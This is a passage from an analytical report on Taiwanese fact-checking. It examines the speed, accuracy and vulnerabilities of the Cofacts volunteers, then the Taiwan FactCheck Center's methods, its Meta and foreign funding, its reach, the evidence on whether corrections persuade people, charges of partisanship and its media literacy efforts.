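The professional fact-checks consisted of 2,631 articles from MyGoPen and the Taiwan FactCheck Center. Zhao and Naaman paired requests with articles that had similar wording and appeared within 45 days of them. They compared the wording using Jaro-Winkler similarity, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as two texts share more characters in roughly the same places, and accepted pairs that scored at least 0.6. Two native speakers checked 100 matches and found 2 errors. All 100 scored above 0.7, so the test did not cover the weaker matches that the study also used.

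In 879 pairs, professionals had not yet published anything when somebody first asked Cofacts. Volunteers answered first in 754 of these cases (86 percent). If same-day answers count as ties, volunteers were first in 618 cases and professionals in 65, with 196 ties. Even without the most active accounts, volunteers answered first more than 80 percent of the time.

However, this comparison leaves out 897 pairs in which professionals had published before anyone asked Cofacts. Counting those, professionals were first in more than half of all pairs. In 454 of the 897, volunteers linked to one of the two professional sites. When a professional article already existed, the median reply took 17 minutes. When professionals never covered the rumor, it took about 12 hours longer, perhaps partly because those rumors were harder to check. Volunteers respond quickly to new rumors, but some of their speed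 comes from passing on professional work. Passing it on is useful too, because most people who receive a rumor won't search a fact-checking site themselves.

The study found weaker evidence that the two groups cover different topics. Volunteers seemed to answer more questions about scams and politics, and professionals more about medicine, but the difference was not statistically significant under two of the three methods.

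### What 98.8 percent accuracy means

To measure accuracy, Zhao and Naaman treated the professionals' verdicts as correct and compared them with the majority of the volunteers' true-or-false labels. They removed cases in which volunteers could have copied an existing professional article, which left 321 items.

| | Professionals: true | Professionals: false |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers: true | 12 | 4 |
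| Volunteers: false | 0 | 305 |

The labels agreed on 317 of the 321 items, or 98.8 percent. But professionals had rated 309 of the items false, so a bot that answered "false" every time would have agreed with them on 96.3 percent.

Volunteers still did better than such a bot, because they got right all 12 true items that it would have got wrong. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, is about 0.85 for this table, which is high. The four disagreements were mostly minor. On a rumor about a church, the volunteer and the professional gave similar answers but chose different labels. On a haze warning, both were right at the time they wrote. The third disagreement was about whether voters had to wear masks at polling stations. In the fourth, a volunteer confirmed that a medical technology existed, while MyGoPen confirmed that a particular hospital didn't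 have it.

The study is thus good evidence that volunteers recognize false rumors of the kind that professionals choose to debunk. It is much weaker evidence that they recognize true messages. They got all 12 true messages right, but that would not be surprising even if their accuracy on true messages were only about 80 percent. Of the 16 items that volunteers called true, professionals rated 4 false.

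This matters because true messages are much more common on Cofacts than in the sample. Across the whole site, 44.9 percent of replies labeled a message as misinformation and 22.2 percent as correct information, so about a third of the true-or-false verdicts were "true", compared with 5 percent in the sample. The accuracy test left out the remaining third of replies, which called a message opinion or impossible to fact-check. The matched pairs contained only 2.4 percent of Cofacts replies, and the accuracy test used only some of those. They don't show how accurate volunteers are on the local or obscure messages that professionals never check.

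The test also compared only labels, so a reply with the right label and a poor explanation, like the one about Canadian marijuana, would count as correct. The most active account wrote 222 of the 363 replies in the test, so the result largely reflects one person's judgment. The magazine D+C concluded from the study that Cofacts' answers are generally just as accurate as those of professionals. That is plausible for popular false rumors, but the study can't establish it for Cofacts as a whole.

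Zhao and Naaman also asked seven Taiwanese graduate students to rate 40 pairs of articles on a scale from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them. The students found the professional articles slightly more objective (4.16 against 3.79) and persuasive (4.14 against 3.83), and the Cofacts replies slightly clearer (4.24 against 4.01). However, seven students from a prestigious university don't represent the older relatives whom many volunteers hope to reach, and the ratings measure how persuasive the articles seemed, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

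### Rumors that change and return

A good reply helps only if the system recognizes the rumor when someone forwards it again. In *The Evolution of Rumors on a Closed Platform during COVID-19*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) studied 210,221 messages that people forwarded to a LINE fact-checking bot, which they don't name, between January and July 2020. They grouped 114,124 of the longer messages by shared words, so that each group contained versions of one rumor.

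One rumor quoted Zhong Nanshan, a Chinese doctor famous from the SARS epidemic, as telling people to stay at home until the Lantern Festival in February. Later versions changed the date to March and then to a festival in June. On April 1, the name in the message changed from Zhong to Chen Shih-chung, Taiwan's health minister. Reports of the message peaked at 205 on April 2, the day the ministry declared it false. Reports rose again to 166 on April 6, just after a long holiday weekend.

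Such changes make stored replies less useful. A reply saying that Zhong never gave this advice doesn't tell a reader whether Taiwan's minister did, so volunteers may need to write a new one even when the software correctly finds the old rumor.

On March 19, the Taiwan FactCheck Center debunked another rumor, that drinking salt water prevents Covid-19. Reports of the rumor peaked eight days later, and translations into several languages followed in April. From cases like these, Wang and colleagues concluded that fact-checks did little to stop false rumors and that major events had more influence.

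Their data can't really show this. They counted reports to a bot, and people report what they doubt. A peak after a fact-check could mean that more people were sharing the rumor, or that the fact-check had made more people suspicious, which would be a success. They also didn't compare these rumors with similar ones that nobody had checked. Billion Lee draws the opposite conclusion, that charts of Cofacts data show misinformation declining rapidly after a reply. The charts can't really show that either, because Wang and colleagues found that peaks were short anyway, so reports might have declined without a reply. The study does show that a fact-check often fails to end a rumor for good.

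### Correcting one's parents

Many volunteers join because of rumors in their families' LINE groups. One told Mei-chun Lee that forwarding the bot's reply was a way to correct parents without hurting their feelings: "I only need to forward what the bot says." Cofacts encourages volunteers to write informally, as they would to friends and family.

Mei-chun Lee argues that people often forward rumors out of care. Many messages combine advice supposedly from a doctor or official with phrases such as "this is a kind reminder". A reply that only corrects the facts ignores that care. In the manuscript, Lee worries that young people use the bot to win arguments with their parents and so deepen the generational divide. The published version, Lee, Boyer and colleagues' *Checking Facts by a Bot* (2024), is more hopeful. It presents Cofacts as both a way for younger people to challenge their parents'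 authority and a way to restart conversations that had broken down.

Both could be true of different families. The fieldwork gives a convincing account of why volunteers take part, but because it centers on them, it can't show how parents usually react. Mei-chun Lee also points out that there is no decisive evidence that older people forward more rumors than others.

Cofacts works only if somebody doubts a message enough to forward it. Auntie Meiyu, one of the chatbots that have used Cofacts' database, works inside LINE chats instead. LINE has also let people add the Cofacts bot to group chats. A bot in the chat can bring a correction to relatives who would never ask for one, but it may also embarrass the person who shared the rumor in front of the whole family. The volunteer who forwarded replies was trying to avoid that embarrassment.

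### Few volunteers and open registration

Cofacts is fragile because nine accounts wrote about four-fifths of its replies. These accounts were also faster, with about 60 percent of their replies coming within a day, compared with 39 percent of everyone else's. If a few of these people stopped, users would wait longer and more messages would go unanswered. Cofacts holds meetups every two months to recruit and train volunteers, and sometimes gives small rewards for good replies. At one meetup in 2017, 18 volunteers and Mei-chun Lee dealt with 123 rumors in an afternoon, but Cofacts needs people who keep answering between meetups.

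Open registration also makes manipulation easy to attempt. In 2018 the team admitted that it had no solution if malicious users or bots took over. In May 2019 someone filled the replies to one hoax with spam. The team discussed what to do but reached no decision, and users' votes soon moved a better reply to the top. In early 2020 the team removed a reply that swore at users and then published a removal policy, which set out a procedure but did not define which replies the team would remove.

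The main safeguard is that everything is public, so anyone can see who wrote a reply, vote against it or add another. This works well when many people are watching, but most requests in Zhao and Naaman's sample had a single reply. If only a dozen people are active each week, a similar number of determined partisans could outvote them on an obscure message. Zhao and Naaman mention the danger of abuse but did not test for it. The few known incidents were crude, and a careful campaign of plausible, slanted replies would be harder to notice.

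Cofacts says it has no ties to any party or politician, but honest volunteers can still be biased. In a Cofacts survey of more than 2,000 people in late 2023, over 85 percent believed that disinformation came from China, and co-founder Billion Lee regretted that some people still thought it was made in Taiwan. Some of it is made there, as the charges over the Osaka posts show. Lee's view doesn't make the replies inaccurate, but a KMT supporter may reasonably want to check the sources of a political one.

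If Cofacts ever became corrupt, Liang's last resort would be the open license, which lets anyone copy the code and data and start a new version with different rules. This would save the old replies, but the new version would still have to find volunteers to answer new rumors.

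## The Taiwan FactCheck Center and whether corrections reach and persuade people

The Taiwan FactCheck Center employs journalists who agree on one verdict, whereas Cofacts shows users whatever its volunteers write. Taiwan Media Watch and the Association for Quality Journalism, two groups that campaign for better news, founded the center in April 2018. Its checks are thorough, but it can't keep up with the rumors, and many people who believe a rumor probably never see the correction. The evidence is mixed on whether corrections persuade the people who see them.

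### From claim to verdict

The center had only six full-time fact-checking reporters in January 2025, so it has to choose which claims to check. According to *台灣事實查核中心如何與Meta合作?*, the center's answers to its critics, it gives priority to claims about public affairs that matter to society, have spread widely and are within its ability to check. It does not check opinions, and it gives the lowest priority to claims it has already checked unless they have become newly important.

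At the launch, co-founder Hu Yuan-hui said at least three people would handle each claim (Taipei Times, 2018). The first would investigate and interview experts if necessary. The second would go through the first person's documents, and the third would review the wording, the logic and the documents again. If they still disagreed, they would ask the center's consultants.

Chen and Ho (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe a case from November 2025 in which a Facebook page used supposed "dark web documents" to claim that Frank Hsieh, Taiwan's former representative in Tokyo, had bribed the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi with jewelry. The checkers found that the emails were in ungrammatical, Chinese-style Japanese and found no trace of the story in Japanese media. They concluded that the claim was baseless.

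Each report carries a label such as "false", "partially false" or "clarification", but the explanation is often more informative. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *網傳「政府補助越南生每月1.5萬元」，是提供各國學生的獎學金，且名額有限* (2026) rated as false a claim that the government gives Vietnamese students NT$15,000 to 20,000 a month. The claim wrongly suggested that the money was only for Vietnamese students. It comes from a scholarship for 450 students a year from all over the world, so some Vietnamese students may well receive it.

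In 2025 the center produced more than 540 fact-checks, 85 explanatory articles and 46 videos. Its chief executive, Eve Chiu, said its 14 staff went through 200 to 300 submissions from the public every day, according to Taiwan News. That is at least 73,000 a year, or more than 130 for every fact-check. Many must be duplicates or unsuitable, but the gap is still large. The center isn't small for its field, since about 73 percent of the organizations in an international survey had ten or fewer full-time staff, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【2024年事實查核形勢報告】科技公司紛畫界線 加深查核組織營運不確定性* (2025).

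### How a verdict reached Facebook users

The center joined Meta's fact-checking program in 2019. When its staff found a false post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, they published a report and sent it to Meta. Meta then added a warning label and a link to the report, notified people who had shared the post, and showed the post to fewer people. The post stayed up, and the center could not remove it or close accounts.

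Some evidence from France suggests that the program reduces the spread of false stories. A researcher worked for 18 months in the fact-checking unit of the news agency AFP and collected data on 944 false stories. According to Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement*, the stories that AFP checked lost reach compared with similar ones it left unchecked. Part of the drop may have come from users' own choices rather than Meta's algorithm. AFP had left some stories unchecked because it lacked time or evidence, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

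Meta excluded statements by serving politicians and candidates from the program, which left a large gap. The center checked these statements anyway, including claims from the 2024 presidential debates, but Meta did not label them or slow their spread.

### Who pays

The center takes no money from governments, parties or politicians and carries no advertising. The Taiwanese bank CTBC helped pay for the launch. Hu said then that Facebook funded no fact-checkers anywhere and that the center wasn't asking it for money. By 2025, Meta supplied nearly half of the center's budget and Google more than 30 percent. The center checks what people post on platforms like theirs.

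Local donors gave very little by comparison. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's donation list for 2023 shows a total of about NT$334,000 (roughly US$11,000) from all donors other than a foundation set up by the investor George Soros.

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the program in the United States and called fact-checkers too politically biased. That December, Chiu told Nikkei Asia that the center's own contract could expire in January 2026. In summaries of the interview, the Taipei Times wrote that Meta's funding had stopped with Zuckerberg's announcement and that Meta hadn't answered the center's requests, while Taiwan News described talks without a firm commitment. The funding almost certainly continued after the announcement, since the center still described itself as Meta's partner in spring 2025 and Meta contributed about half of that year's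 budget.

It's less clear what happened after January 2026. That month Meta said the program was still running outside the United States. Indicator confirmed that Meta had renewed many foreign contracts until the end of 2026, often for much less money, but did not say whether the center's was one of them. It seems most likely that the center's contract was renewed on worse terms. Either way, the center was still publishing in May, and in November the police were still advising voters to consult it.

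Meta still plans to introduce Community Notes, which replaced its fact-checkers in the United States, worldwide. Users write the notes, and Meta publishes one only if enough contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In a comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2025), Chiu accepted the notes as a supplement but urged Meta to keep supporting professional fact-checkers. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that the board, which advises Meta on its content rules, later warned that a blanket worldwide rollout could do harm in countries heading into elections.

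The center objects that this system rewards agreement rather than evidence. In Taiwan, a note that both camps accept might well persuade more people than a verdict that one camp distrusts. But the rumors that divide the camps most are the least likely to get such a note.

### How many people see corrections

Austin Wang found in research during the 2020 election that only 24 percent of Taiwanese looked at fact-checking sites, and half of those never returned after their first visit.

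More recent surveys give much higher figures. Researchers at National Taiwan University surveyed 2,422 people in October 2024 and 2,755 a year later. *Truth Matters* (Li) and *Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey* (Sung, 2026) summarize the results for the center. The center has an obvious interest in the results, but the university's researchers ran the surveys.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
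| Know that fact-checking organizations exist | 58.6% | 74% | 79.2% |
| Use them | 46.9% often or occasionally | 65.5% often or occasionally | 67.5% have used them |
| Trust them | 60.4% find them credible | 68.4% find them credible | Nearly 70% have a positive view |

Awareness clearly rose. Use and trust rose strongly between 2023 and 2024, but it's unclear whether they have changed since, because the later differences are small and the summaries describe the answers differently. Both samples came from the university's web survey panel, whose members are all 20 or over. Panel members are probably more comfortable online than the average person, and perhaps more interested in public affairs. Li also points out that the 2024 survey asked about fact-checking organizations in general, so its figures don't show how many people know or trust the center.

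The gap between Wang's 24 percent and the later 67 percent may partly reflect real growth, especially during the pandemic. But someone who once read a fact-check forwarded by a cousin could truthfully say they had used one, even if they had never visited a fact-checking site. People also tend to overstate habits they think they should have. Neither figure shows how many people who believed a particular rumor later saw its correction, which matters most.

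Wang describes a study in the journal *Political Communication* that comes closer to this. It examined several major false stories on Twitter in 2022 and found that fact-checks made up 1.2 percent of the discussion. The fact-checks typically appeared four days after the false story, when interest was fading, and circulated mostly among accounts on the same political side. The percentage can't be applied to Taiwan's closed LINE chats, but the delay is a problem on any platform.

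The Taiwan FactCheck Center's readers mostly find its work through LINE. The center reported that in a survey from late 2024, 71 percent said they got its articles from its LINE account, while 28 percent actively visited its website. This suggests that counting website visits misses many readers. But the survey drew on people the center already reaches. The 680 people who gave valid answers had responded to invitations on social media, messaging apps and the center's newsletters, and three-quarters had a university degree.

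The 2025 national survey also included an experiment about LINE groups. Researchers described groups that differed in six ways, including size, topic, political leaning and whether they were moderated, and asked respondents which seemed most vulnerable to misinformation. Moderation affected their answers most. Sung concludes that it is the most important factor in preventing misinformation from spreading, but the experiment measured only people's opinions of imaginary groups. It is still plausible that an active administrator helps, since a relative or neighbor in the chat can respond before a professional fact-checker has heard of the rumor.

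### Whether corrections change minds

In December 2019, Bauer and Wilson tested a real rumor on 561 people from an online panel at National Chengchi University. The participants were better educated than the general population and leaned slightly toward the pan-Green camp. The rumor claimed that President Tsai Ing-wen's government was considering leasing Taiping Island, which Taiwan controls in the South China Sea, to the United States as a military outpost. Chiu Yi, a former KMT legislator, had posted early versions in 2016.

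Bauer and Wilson randomly divided the participants into three groups. One saw only the rumor, one saw the rumor followed immediately by the foreign ministry's denial, and one saw neither. Those who saw the denial found the rumor somewhat less credible, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their average rating stayed above 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, so many remained unsure.

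The denial had clearer effects on political attitudes. People who saw it supported the DPP more than those who saw only the rumor did. Compared with people who saw neither text, they also approved less of the mainland government and favored independence more. Only the effect on independence remained statistically significant after a strict correction for testing many outcomes, and it was similar among blue and green supporters.

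Neither text mentioned China, so participants seem to have made the connection themselves. The experiment therefore shows a backlash against China, but it didn't test what happens when a fact-checker names China as the source. It also shows that an accurate correction can have political effects, so a KMT supporter who thinks that corrections help the other side may be right.

The evidence that the correction divided people along party lines was mixed. Although the denial cleared a DPP government, it significantly reduced belief in the rumor among blue supporters but not among green ones. Blue supporters who saw the denial approved of the KMT more than those who saw only the rumor, while green supporters who saw it approved of the KMT less. These differences in approval were not significant, and the groups were small.

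In 2023 the political scientist Chang Yu-tzung found a stronger partisan pattern. Taiwanese partisans accepted corrections that helped their own party and resisted others. Both results could be right if a rumor about giving up territory appeals to a loyalty both camps share and most other rumors don't. Bauer and Wilson mention a rumor that might have worked differently, a 2017 claim that the government would ban burning incense in temples. Officials denied it several times, but more than 10,000 people from over 100 temples marched in protest.

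Even so, Victoria Chen found no backfire effect, which agrees with the experiments on humorous corrections. Fact-checkers therefore have little reason to stay silent for fear of making things worse.

Corrections probably have less effect outside experiments. Bauer and Wilson's participants saw the denial right after the rumor and answered questions immediately, whereas most people see a correction days later, if at all. Fifty-seven percent of the center's readers said its reports had changed their views, but people who follow a fact-checker are more willing than most to believe one.

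### The charge of partisanship

If partisans resist unwelcome corrections, it matters whether they regard the center as neutral. Critics accuse it of choosing topics unfairly, censoring Facebook posts and hiding its finances. The center answers that it publishes its criteria and accounts, names its major donors, and checks politicians from every camp. It also points to its certification since November 2018 by the International Fact-Checking Network, which reviews organizations for transparency and impartiality.

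On censorship, the center says it adds information and deletes nothing. This is true of its own work, but the center knows that Meta will show the posts it reports to fewer people. Reducing a post's reach is much milder than deleting it, but it does more than add information.

The center has checked claims that suited the green camp. In January 2025 it found that politicians on all sides of a budget dispute were picking the figures that favored them. After a knife attack in Taipei that December, it dealt with rumors that the attacker belonged to a Chinese "fifth column". However, the center chose these examples for its own review of the year. Counting verdicts for and against each party wouldn't show whether the center is biased either. The DPP runs the national government, so even a neutral checker would probably correct more false attacks on the DPP than on the KMT. A fair test would compare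 the claims the center chose to check with a sample of all the rumors in circulation.

Of the readers who answered the center's survey, 33 percent supported the DPP, 5 percent the KMT and 4 percent the smaller Taiwan People's Party, while about half had no preference. The gap between the DPP and the KMT is a bad sign for an organization that needs to reach both camps, although KMT supporters may have been less willing to answer. It is not evidence that the verdicts are biased.

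In early 2025 a rumor claimed that USAID, the American government's aid agency, had funded the center through Soros's Open Society Foundations. Co-founder Lo Shih-hung replied that the center had never received USAID money, the Taipei Times reported. The center did receive NT$14.49 million (about US$441,000) from the foundations between 2021 and 2024, and its *「台灣事實查核中心」接受「開放社會基金會」(OSF)捐款說明* lists the amounts by year. A representative of the foundations told the center that this money came from Soros.

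Cofacts volunteers checked the center's account against American spending records and found no USAID grant to it. The only USAID grant they found to the Open Society Foundations was for research on economic recovery after Covid-19. The rumor was false, but it was easy to believe because the center did depend on foreign money. Lo said raising more money in Taiwan would protect the center from such smears.

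Refusing government money also doesn't rule out other ties to the government. Liu's law thesis, *Deciding What's True* (2026), examines the increasingly close relationship between the state and fact-checkers and the concerns this raises about free speech, though Liu still sees professional strengths in fact-checking, including its journalistic ethics. A Taiwanese minister told the Japan Fact-check Center that the government invites fact-checkers to its events and that officials sometimes attend theirs (*Taiwan Minister Warns of Disinformation from China*). Suspicious people can cite such contact, though it is not evidence that officials influence verdicts.

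### Teaching people before the rumor arrives

Even a fact-checker that everyone trusts can correct a rumor only after it appears. When the center launched in 2018, Lin Fu-yueh of Taiwan Media Watch called media literacy "the fundamental solution". The center has since taught older people and college students to check information, as Meedan's *Strengthening fact-checking with media literacy, technology and collaboration* describes. In 2021, Google gave the center US$1 million for this work, according to Focus Taiwan's *Google donates US$1 million to fund media literacy initiatives in Taiwan* (2021).

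The spread of scams and AI strengthens the case for teaching. In the 2025 national survey, people encountered investment scams more often than political misinformation. Sung also describes accounts with "AI doctors", who may be invented or copied from real physicians. The accounts first give harmless health tips or sell supplements, and can turn to politics around an election. Someone who has learned to look up who runs an account might distrust such videos from the start.

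Wang recommends teaching people to calm down before reacting to a post and to check who is behind it. Wang also cites small experiments in which people took more care over accuracy when they could gain from it, especially those who were worst at judging information. Wang therefore talks to audiences about the stock market, where people who believed false predictions that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's shares would collapse could have lost money. Wang says this has worked well in recent talks, though that is Wang's own impression, and admits the approach won't interest people who own no shares.

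There is much less evidence that the center's courses work than that they are needed. A useful test would randomly offer some people a place in a course and check months later whether they still recognized false messages and still believed true ones. Checking both matters because a course could make people suspicious of everything. Overconfidence is another risk. More than 70 percent of respondents in the 2025 survey were confident that they could recognize AI-generated falsehoods, and 64 percent mostly relied on their own knowledge and experience to judge information. The most useful lesson for such people may be when to look something up.
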